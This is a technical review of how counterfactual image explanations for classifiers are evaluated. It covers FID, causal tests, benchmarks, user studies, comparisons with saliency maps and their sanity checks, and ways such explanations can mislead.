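FID, the usual score for realism, compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the network's features for the counterfactuals $q$ and the real images $p$:

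$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_q - m_p\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(C_q + C_p - 2\,(C_q C_p)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It doesn't depend on which original each counterfactual came from, so in the worked example the generators $10+2u$ and $10-2u$ both have an FID of 0, even though they turn the input 3 into different members of class B.

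Vaeth and colleagues point out that FID can't score a single image, so they use the image's probability under a generative model. FID also varies with the number of images. Studies often compute it only for the images that flipped the classifier's prediction, and Jeanneret and colleagues warn that comparing these FIDs is meaningless if the flip rates differ a lot.

Keeping original pixels lowers FID, as it does with MaskDiME, and ACE's final step pastes them back over most of the picture. Jeanneret and colleagues report results with and without this step in their paper on TIME, for smiles on CelebA-HQ. The results here are for the first of ACE's two variants. Split FID compares the counterfactuals made from one half of the dataset with the real images in the other half, so no counterfactual is compared with its own original.

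| Method | Predictions flipped | FID | Split FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE without pasting | 95.7% | 26.1 | 36.8 | 0.802 | 2.33 |
| ACE with pasting | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.894 | 1.56 |
| TIME | 97.1% | 10.98 | 23.8 | 0.790 | 2.97 |

Pasting cuts ACE's FID by 88% and moves ACE from well behind TIME to well ahead. It also helps the viewer by leaving fewer changes to examine. But the lower FID doesn't mean the edited region looks better, and Jeanneret and colleagues found that ACE's edited regions were blurry. Split FID reduces the bias without removing it, since pasting still lowers that score by 45%.

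### Diversity and faithfulness

If several different changes would each flip the prediction, a single image can show only one of them. Bender and colleagues make two counterfactuals of the same original, record the attribute changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and compute

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

This score is 0 if both images show the same change and 1 if the changes are unrelated. Two irrelevant changes can score as well as two relevant ones.

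Faithfulness has no agreed measure, because nobody knows exactly what a classifier's decisions on ordinary photographs depend on. The measure used for ECCCo is distance from the classifier's own samples, but this distance can change even when none of the classifier's decisions do. Bender and colleagues instead use images with two competing features, one of which covers many more pixels. They compute how often the larger feature dominates and how often the counterfactuals change it. Their dominant rate is the second rate divided by the first. They treat higher values as better, although a ratio of 1 would seem ideal and one of their results is 1.04.

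### Criteria that conflict

| Improving | Can worsen | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Proximity | Stronger settings in TIME flip more predictions but change the face more |
| Proximity | Realism | The nearest counterfactual to the input 3, just above 4.84, is unusual in both classes |
| Realism | Faithfulness | An autoencoder can draw a believable 7 even if the classifier hasn't learned what a 7 looks like |
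| Sparsity | Realism | Adding only a beard to a woman's face gives a combination that CelebA hardly contains |
| Diversity | Proximity | A second, different change can't be smaller than the smallest one |

One could combine the scores into a weighted sum, but the right weights depend on the purpose. Someone learning to recognise butterflies needs realistic pictures. A developer looking for faults may prefer an ugly image that shows what the classifier uses. Bender and colleagues argue that such an image is more valuable than a beautiful one that doesn't show this.

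The scores may also cover different images. In one of Bender and colleagues' datasets, each picture shows a square on a plain background. ACE's counterfactuals there had a non-adversarial rate of 100% and a sparsity of 99.5%, but both scores cover only the 3.4% of images whose predictions ACE flipped.

### Three tests for causal counterfactuals

Some models are meant to show what an image would have been if its label had been different, which is a stronger claim than flipping a prediction. Monteiro and colleagues derive three tests from properties that hold in every causal model in Pearl's theory:

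1. Composition: changing nothing must return the original. The error is the distance between the image and its reconstruction.
2. Effectiveness: the intended attribute must change. A separate classifier reads the attribute from the new image, and the researchers compare its answer with the requested value.
3. Reversibility: changing the attribute back must restore the image. This is cycle consistency, which here serves as a test instead of a training penalty.

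They tried the tests on MNIST digits in random colours and included two models that can't produce counterfactuals. One returns its input, and the other decodes a random code under the requested label.

| Model | Error after changing nothing | New digit recognised | Error after changing the digit back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Autoencoder with random codes | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
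| Autoencoder | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| Adversarial network | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

The first model has perfect scores on two of the tests, and the second does well on the third. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the tests can show which model is best only if one clearly wins all three. Even a model that does so might be wrong, since the generator that turned thick, upright As into slanted Bs also passes every test.

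After ten rounds of changing nothing, the ordinary autoencoder's error had risen from 6.0 to 17.4. This is close to the error with random codes, so the image kept little of the original digit.

The tests can also conflict within one model. On CelebA-HQ faces, Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical autoencoder with 42 latent variables. Inferring all 42 from the original image gave a composition error of 3.7 and an effectiveness score for smiles of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Inferring only eight raised the effectiveness score to 0.93 but also raised the composition error to 20.9.

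The second test also relies on the classifier that predicts the attribute. If colour is linked to the digit in the training data, the classifier may predict the digit from its colour. Training on such data lowered the digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 90.7%, and resampling the data to break the link raised it to 96.7%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

### How the families compared

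Melistas and colleagues benchmarked an ordinary autoencoder, a hierarchical autoencoder and an adversarial network. They used normalizing flows only to model attributes such as stroke thickness, so the benchmark doesn't show how well flows produce counterfactual images. They left out reversibility because some changes can't be undone.

| Measure | Autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | Adversarial network |
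|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: pixel error after changing nothing | 2.60 | 0.44 | 3.81 |
| Digits: new digit recognised | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Digits: FID | 10.1 | 5.4 | 35.6 |
| Brain scans: LPIPS after changing nothing | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
| Brain scans: error in the requested ventricle size | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Brain scans: FID | 278 | 75 | 114 |
| Faces with four linked attributes: FID | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |

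The hierarchical autoencoder did best on most measures. The adversarial network produced the most realistic faces with four linked attributes, but it didn't preserve the person's identity or the background. Part of the autoencoders' advantage comes from a formula that adjusts the original pixels, whereas the adversarial network rebuilds the whole image from a latent code.

The labels had no effect on the hierarchical autoencoder's face images until the researchers trained it further with attribute classifiers. They scored it with different classifiers. It also failed on faces of 256 by 256 pixels, so its lead may not extend to larger photographs.

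Melistas and colleagues added a measure of minimality, the counterfactual latent divergence. It is low when the counterfactual is further from the original image than most images of the old class are, but nearer than most images of the new class are. On brain scans, the three models scored 0.352, 0.347 and 0.353, so this measure barely distinguished models whose FIDs differed almost fourfold.

The main comparison left out diffusion models, which nobody had yet adapted to causal graphs with several linked attributes. Later studies have tested them in different ways. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses all three tests. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* omits the composition test as ill-defined under guidance, because guidance strengthens the label even when the label stays the same. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter composition test,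 which checks whether making several changes one at a time gives the same image as making them all at once.

The tests still conflict in newer models. In Vishnubhatla and colleagues' study of brain scans, the method that was best at restoring the original image made less than half of the requested change.

### Starting from the purpose of an explanation

Bender and colleagues argue that methods for counterfactual images have concentrated too much on image quality and small changes. They start instead from requirements that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for explaining expert systems. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), has a mechanism for each of three requirements:

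- Fidelity means that the explanation describes what the classifier does. A diffusion model keeps the image realistic, and the search follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so small local irregularities have less influence.
- Understandability means that a person can take the explanation in. SCE penalises pixel changes and pastes original pixels back after every step, whereas ACE does so only at the end.
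- Sufficiency means that the explanation contains enough to act on. Once SCE has found one counterfactual, it blocks the changes it has already used and looks for another.

The researchers measure usefulness by having a simulated user, who knows the right answers, correct the training data with the help of the counterfactuals. They then retrain the classifier and report the gain, which is the share of its errors that disappeared. An increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the errors, so the gain is 50%.

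In the tissue images below, cancerous samples came from one hospital and benign samples from another, so the classifier could use the hospital as a shortcut.

| Images | Method | Predictions flipped | Flips that carry over | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles with a copyright mark | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |
| Tissue from two hospitals | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
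| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 22.0% |

On the tissue images, SCE ranked last by flip rate and DiME ranked first. But retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 22% of the errors, while retraining with DiME's made the classifier slightly worse.

The carry-over rates probably overstate SCE's performance, because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. The gain is better evidence, although a real user would know less than the simulated one.

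Bender and colleagues also tested SCE on the pictures of squares with each mechanism removed in turn. Without smoothing, SCE flipped only 2% of the predictions. Without the search for different changes, diversity fell from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%. Diversity therefore added little to how useful the explanations were in this simple case.

### Do the scores match people's ratings?

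*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard measures with people's ratings of explanations. The study used tabular data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, not images. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of the 85 explanations for qualities such as understandability, plausibility and how satisfying they were.

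Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. This score compares the counterfactual's distance from its new class with its distance from the nearest other class. The correlation was 0.31, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six measures, including proximity and sparsity, had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

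The results also differed between datasets. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity, and they found no significant pattern for heart disease. The directions of these preferences are uncertain because they describe a scale on which 1 is the most favourable answer and 4 the least, but treat higher numbers as approval without mentioning that they reversed the scores.

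Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in several kinds of prediction model, and on average even the best kind predicted ratings worse than always guessing the mean rating.

This is good evidence against a strong general link between the measures and people's opinions. A moderate link is still possible, because with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. All the explanations were valid and came from one method (CFProto), and their average ratings differed little, so there wasn't much variation to predict. It's an open question whether the measures for images would do any better.

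### Can people find a classifier's biases?

Someone can like an explanation and still misunderstand the classifier, so *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested what people learned. The study used generated images of two imaginary animals that are made of blocks and differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape also correlated with the type of animal, but background and posture didn't.

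In one method, the classifier is an invertible network that turns an image into a code $z$, followed by a linear score $w^\top z + b$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the code and running the network backwards produces a counterfactual. The method uses no separate generative model that could introduce changes of its own.

One group of participants saw these counterfactuals, while a second saw only a grid of ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers already knew the answers, because they could change one attribute at a time and see how often the prediction changed.

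| Attribute | Predictions changed by this attribute alone | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | 71.0% | 70.4% |

Overall, the 62 people with counterfactuals answered correctly 84.5% of the time and the 71 people with the grid 80.8%, which isn't a significant difference. The counterfactuals made it significantly easier to recognise that leg position and colour mattered, but significantly harder to recognise that the background didn't matter.

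The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, by about 0.045 compared with 0.662 for leg position. In their written answers, 21 participants mentioned this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. They had some reason to, since changing the background alone flipped 2.6% of the predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape. But block shape tended to move the score in a consistent direction, while the background's effect was essentially random.

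## How counterfactual images differ from gradient-based saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its influence on a classifier's output. People usually view the scores as a heat map over the image. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution methods, which include saliency maps, as the most prominent way to explain deep networks. A gradient-based map requires only the classifier and the image, whereas most counterfactual images also require a generative model.

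### What the numbers in a map mean

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give formulas for the common types of map. Let $S(x)$ be the classifier's score for one class, before the network turns its scores into probabilities. The plain gradient map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

If a pixel's value in the saliency map is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. This holds only for small changes. Many displays show only the absolute size of each value, so the reader can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

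A gradient can also be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose the score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall to 0 if the pixel were black. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar x$, typically all black:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar x) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\bigr)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

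In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the pixel gets $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is exactly how much it added to the score. The values for all the pixels sum to $S(x) - S(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares several methods on a generalisation of this property. With a black baseline, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so the map of a white digit on black can't highlight a place where a stroke is missing.

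Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. The last convolutional layer of a network represents the image as a stack of small grids $A^k$, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. If a grid has $Z$ cells, the map is

$$\alpha^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}} = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha^k A^k\Bigr)$$

The weight $\alpha^k$ measures how much the score rises, on average, when pattern $k$ gets stronger. If two patterns have weights 2 and −1, a cell where their strengths are 3 and 4 gets $6 - 4 = 2$. A cell with strengths 1 and 4 would get −2, which the formula replaces with 0. A high number therefore marks a region containing patterns that favour the class, but the map does not show which regions count against it.

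### Where the output is sensitive, and what would be there instead

If a driving-scene classifier predicts "stop", a good saliency map highlights the traffic light. A counterfactual image shows the same light turned green. For a brain scan, the map may highlight the edges of the ventricles, while the counterfactual shows how much larger or smaller the ventricles would be if the prediction were different.

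Texture is even harder to read from a saliency map. Pneumonia makes part of a lung look cloudy on an X-ray where a healthy lung looks clear. A map can highlight that area whether the classifier predicts pneumonia or a healthy lung, so the viewer has to guess what the classifier is responding to. Chowdhury and colleagues also complain that class activation maps, a family that includes Grad-CAM, tend to highlight similar regions for similar classes.

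A signed gradient contains some of the missing information because it gives a direction of change for every pixel and colour channel. But it describes an infinitesimal step, and on real networks a step in that direction often produces the faint texture of an adversarial example instead of a green light.

### A direction and a destination

Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of explanation. For any class $y'$,

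$$\log p(y' \mid x) = \log p(x \mid y') + \log p(y') - \log p(x)$$

If we subtract the same equation for the original class $y$, the term $\log p(x)$ cancels. The class frequencies $p(y')$ and $p(y)$ don't depend on the image, so they disappear when we take the gradient:

$$\nabla_x \bigl[\log p(y' \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x)\bigr] = \nabla_x \bigl[\log p(x \mid y') - \log p(x \mid y)\bigr]$$

The left side is an ideal classifier's saliency map for the question "why $y$ and not $y'$?". The right side depends only on the distributions that an ideal conditional generative model has learned, so such a model determines the ideal classifier's gradient.

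In the earlier worked example, class A has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and class B has mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The gradient is

$$-\frac{x - 10}{4} + (x - 2) = \frac{3x + 2}{4}$$

At the input 3, the gradient is 2.75. Its positive sign means that a slightly larger input would be better evidence for B, but the gradient doesn't show how much larger the input should be. At 12, where the label swap ends, the gradient is 9.5, so someone following it would continue past 12.

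| Input from class A | Gradient | Label swap gives |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | 4 |
| about −0.67 | 0 | about 4.67 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 12 |

The gradient and the label swap can even point in opposite directions. At −1 the gradient is negative, because B has wider tails and the classifier therefore also classifies very low numbers as B, but the label swap raises the input from −1 to 4. At −0.67 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would be blank, but the label swap still changes the input by more than 5.

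### Gradients of an ordinary classifier

The identity holds for the true probabilities, which a trained classifier only approximates. In the earlier example with a plant and a background, the true gradient from A to B is (4, 4), and swapping the label makes the same change. The classifier that uses only the plant is right 97.7% of the time, yet its gradient is (1, 0). That is the better answer for someone studying this classifier, but it doesn't describe how the two classes of photograph differ.

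A classifier can have the wrong gradient even when its outputs are almost perfect. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the training loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, this changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10.

They also raise a more basic objection to maps made from the score of a single class, which much of the literature uses. As with the scores that ECCCo uses, adding the same function $g$ of the image to every class's score $f_i$ changes no prediction, but it does change the gradients:

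$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

The gradient of each score can therefore take any value. Suppose the scores in the worked example are $\log p(x \mid A)$ and $\log p(x \mid B)$. At $x = 3$, the gradient of B's score is 1.75. Subtracting $5x$ from both scores changes this gradient to −3.25, which reverses the sign of B's saliency map but leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged.

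Taking the gradient of the difference between two scores avoids this problem, because $g$ cancels and the result is still 2.75. The same term cancels in a classifier's probabilities, so they determine only the ratio between the two classes' densities at each point. The label swap depends on each density separately, so a classifier can't determine the destination 12.

The gradients of a single score can be arbitrary, yet they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because ordinary training happens to produce scores resembling the log-densities of real images. To test this, they trained versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra penalties that should strengthen or weaken the resemblance. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and tested whether a separate classifier could recognise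 them.

| Version | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Resemblance weakened | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Resemblance strengthened (score matching) | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradients of the last two versions were also better at identifying unimportant pixels, which Srinivas and Fleuret tested by replacing those pixels with the image's mean value and measuring accuracy. These gradients were even better than the ordinary network's own at finding pixels that could be replaced with little effect on that network's accuracy. This supports the idea that a sensible-looking map reflects what the data look like, possibly more than how a particular classifier decides. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using single-score gradients for interpretation, but if people must use them, they recommend networks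 trained in one of these two ways. They don't explain why ordinary training produces the resemblance.

### Maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues checked whether saliency maps depend on the classifier. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. They used a large network for ImageNet photographs and smaller ones for MNIST and for pictures of clothing.

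| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. This happens because the method multiplies by the factor $x - \bar x$, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. The signed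 values lost their correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers became random, but a person looking at the heat map might not notice.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned what randomisation tests measure. It repeated them on images that each contained a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed. The result of a randomisation test therefore depends on the images, because when a photograph has one obvious object, there is little else for a map to highlight, whatever the network's weights are.

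The result of a weight-randomisation test also depends on how one compares the maps. For one network in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but they shared only 10.9% of their most important patches, about what chance would give. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomisation from the output layer down, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites those shortcomings but still runs the test as one diagnostic among others.

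Researchers still use the tests, but few now treat passing them as sufficient. A checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting at least one of them, along with separate measures of faithfulness and stability. It advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning solely on a method that hardly responds to the model's weights. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews the main alternative, altering the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes. The result depends on the size of the altered patches and what replaces them. The study also cites evidence that invisible changes to an image can alter its saliency map.

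### No generator to add its own errors

Despite these problems, a gradient map has the advantage of coming from the classifier itself, so it can't contain a generator's blur, or a damp background that a generator added because it usually accompanies the plant. Computing the plain gradient also takes only one backward pass through the network and no additional training. Even a map that looks like noise may accurately show how the classifier responds to small changes.

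Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both kinds of explanation. They call saliency methods good sanity checks that offer limited insight, and they object that many counterfactual methods rely on an external encoder and generator and so bypass the features that the classifier has learned. Their own method, Mirror-CFE, encodes the image with the classifier, moves the resulting features across the decision boundary, and trains a generator to turn them back into a picture. The generator still needs careful training. When they simply penalised the pixel distance from the original, the generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the prediction.

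### Counterfactual X-rays against heat maps

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, tested which kind of explanation helps people without medical training. They trained a classifier to distinguish healthy lungs from lungs with the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia, and it classified 91.7% of test X-rays correctly. To make counterfactuals, they trained a pair of adversarial networks to translate X-rays of each class into the other, with a penalty whenever the classifier didn't return the target class. The translated images changed the prediction 94.7% of the time, compared with 37.8% when the networks were trained without the penalty. A perfect translation between classes would have flipped the predictions of such an accurate classifier about nine times out of ten, so the networks trained without the penalty must have missed something that the classifier uses.

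The researchers randomly assigned participants to see counterfactual images, LRP heat maps or LIME heat maps, and analysed the answers of 118 people, eight of whom had experience in health care. LRP passes a relevance score backwards through the network from the output to the pixels. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around an image, and in this study it highlighted the five most important segments. Neither is one of the three gradient maps described above.

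All participants saw the same 12 X-rays. The classifier was right about six and wrong about six, divided equally between the two predictions. A slider blended each X-ray into its counterfactual or heat map. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's, and then learned the classifier's answer. At the end, they described what they thought the classifier relied on, and two annotators scored whether the descriptions mentioned cloudiness or clarity.

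The table gives the advantage of the counterfactual group in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| Measure | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's decision | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |

An advantage of 1.5 is very large. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with counterfactuals did better than about 93% of those with heat maps. Participants with counterfactuals were also more confident, but only when their predictions were correct. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group despite understanding it less well, and Mertes and colleagues suggest this trust may not have been justified.

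However, the prediction task gave counterfactuals an unfair advantage. A counterfactual nearly always belongs to the class that the classifier did not predict. If the lungs became cloudier as the slider moved, the original prediction must have been "healthy", and anyone who noticed this could answer correctly without knowing what the classifier relies on. The heat maps contained no such clue, partly because the researchers had removed evidence against the prediction after it confused people in a pilot study. The participants' descriptions are better evidence of understanding, and they showed a smaller but still substantial advantage for counterfactuals. Some people with heat maps wrote that the classifier relied on the spine, the abdomen or the armpits.

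Mertes and colleagues expect counterfactuals to help most when texture matters, as it does here, and don't claim this for tasks that depend on the presence or position of objects. They also deliberately made the changes strong enough for beginners to see, which might not suit a radiologist.

### Subtracting one image from the other

Subtracting the original image $x$ from the counterfactual $x'$ produces a map, $x' - x$. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) uses an adversarial network to produce such maps and locate signs of disease in medical images. In Zhao (2020), *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, the generator produces the difference directly. On images of digits, red marks show strokes to erase and blue marks show strokes to add. To turn one 7 into a 4, the method removed the top bar and added a vertical stroke on the left. Two older methods in the comparison found the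 missing stroke but not the surplus bar. Zhao's method was fast, at about 200 images per second, but did less well on photographs of birds.

Adding the signed difference to the original image recovers the counterfactual, so a viewer who has both loses no information. A heat map of absolute differences shows only where a new colour or texture appeared, not the colour or texture itself. Like pixel distance, it also exaggerates slight shifts, which light up every edge, while a subtle change in texture may hardly show. The interface described in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) gives radiologists both an animation from the original to the counterfactual and a heat map to help them find the changes.

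Difference maps are easily mistaken for saliency maps, but they measure how much each pixel changed, not how much the change affected the classifier. In the plant example, the difference is (4, 4), although the background has no effect. Computing integrated gradients with the original as the baseline and the counterfactual as the input corrects this. For the classifier that uses only the plant, the result is $(4 \times 1,\; 4 \times 0) = (4, 0)$, and the total of 4 is exactly how much the score rose. For photographs, the straight path between the two images consists of blends that resemble double exposures, where the classifier's gradients may be unreliable.

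### Scores for named features

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, give scores to features that people can name instead of to pixels. They start by encoding the image as a latent code $z$, then repeatedly change the code in the direction that raises the classifier's output $f$ for the image that the generator $G$ decodes:

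$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f\bigl(G(z)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The search stops when the output reaches a chosen target, and it has no distance penalty to adjust. Like a saliency map, it uses the classifier's gradient, but it can only make changes that the generator can produce.

To describe the result, they train a separate predictor $g_a$ for each attribute $a$, such as lipstick or glasses, and calculate

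$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}$$

If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7. The attribute predictors can be simple linear models on the latent code, so they take little compute to train. Unlike pixel scores, attribute scores make sense when averaged over many images. Goldwasser and Hooker reverse the sign for counterfactuals that lower the classifier's output, so that opposite changes don't cancel.

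The study applied this to classifiers of CelebA faces and averaged 100 counterfactuals for each. Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the features most associated with the predictions "young", "attractive" and "female". A developer could get this summary without inspecting the images one by one. The study doesn't compare the counterfactuals with those of many other methods, and some photographs changed noticeably when the generator merely reconstructed them.

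Only attributes on the list can receive a score. In one case the method removed a person's hair below the ears to change the predicted gender, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the most visible change received no score. The closest attribute, wavy hair, did appear among the top features. The scores also have the same weakness as a difference map. If the generator tends to draw lipstick and arched eyebrows together, both will score highly even when the classifier responds only to the lipstick.

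## Where counterfactual images mislead

### Shortcuts that the generator can't draw

A generator that always draws lipstick and arched eyebrows together shows more than the classifier uses, but a generator can also leave out a feature the classifier does use. Suppose a hospital stamps a small tag on the scans of its diseased patients, and a classifier returns "diseased" whenever it finds the tag. A generator that blurs small details can't draw the tag. Changing a healthy scan's label to "diseased" then adds a lesion but no tag, and the classifier still returns "healthy".

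Investigating this failure may reveal the shortcut, but viewers who see only the successful counterfactuals will miss it. If either the lesion or the tag is enough to produce the classification, the swap succeeds and there is no failure to investigate.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, give an example of such a blind spot. They trained networks to turn one type of brain MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). One kind of network learned from paired scans of the same brain by minimising only the pixel error. They trained it 11 times, with tumours in 0% to 100% of the training scans. Its error was high only when none of the training scans showed tumours, because it then couldn't properly draw the tumours in new scans. A generator trained only on healthy brains would be equally useless for finding out how a classifier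 responds to tumours.

One check is to encode and decode an image under its own label and run the classifier on the result. In the tag example, a diseased scan loses its tag, so the prediction changes although the label did not. A healthy scan passes because it has no tag to lose, so the check needs scans from both classes. Some diffusion methods also pass automatically because they store the noise from every step and replay it. This reproduces the original exactly, including the tag, even if the decoder could never add a tag to another scan.

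A safer approach is to plant a shortcut and see whether the counterfactuals reveal it. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) selected training photographs of fireboats and lifeboats so that a jet of water predicted the class. Their method then ranked the jet first among the features that affected the classifier. This test was fairly easy because they had selected the photographs using the same internal feature that the method was supposed to find.

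Counterfactual images sometimes reveal shortcuts that nobody had suspected. This makes them useful for finding shortcuts, but not for certifying that a classifier has none.

### Invisible changes that flip the prediction

Suppose a classifier returns "smiling" when its score, $s + 5r$, is positive, where $s$ is how much a person smiles and $r$ is the strength of a faint pattern in the image. A face starts with $s = -1$ and $r = 0$. An edit raises $s$ by 0.2 and $r$ by 0.4, so the score rises from −1 to 1.2. The viewer sees a slightly different mouth and assumes that it changed the prediction, but the mouth contributed only 0.2 of the 2.2-point increase.

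The retrained-classifier test, which Bender and colleagues used in 2025 to evaluate SCE, can catch this by running the edited image through a second network trained to imitate the first. In the example, the second network responds to smiles the same way but not to this pattern, so its score only reaches −0.8 and its prediction doesn't change. Bender and Morik explain in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) that training the second network from scratch avoids attacks specific to the first network's weights. Because the second network learns from the first network's predictions, it should still pick up most of the same shortcuts.

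Bender, Kunz and colleagues applied the test to classifiers of blond hair in CelebA. In 98% of the training images, the person's sex also predicted the label. The first column below counts only edits that flipped the original classifier. The second counts all faces, so a method can't score well in that column by flipping a few easy ones. The gain is again the share of errors eliminated by retraining with the counterfactuals. DiDAE is the study's own method.

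| Method | Flips that carry over | Faces with a flip that carries over | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.9% | 19.5% | 16.0% |
| FastDiME | 28.5% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 82.7% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

DiME's two rates are almost equal, so it must have flipped nearly every face, but about four in five of those flips didn't carry over. The study describes DiME's changes as faint and low in contrast.

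*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduced ACE, acknowledges that attacks on ordinary classifiers create imperceptible noise. To remove this noise without changing the classifier, ACE filters the image through a diffusion model before passing it to the classifier. This doesn't seem to have been enough for the blond-hair classifiers, where only 32.7% of ACE's flips carried over.

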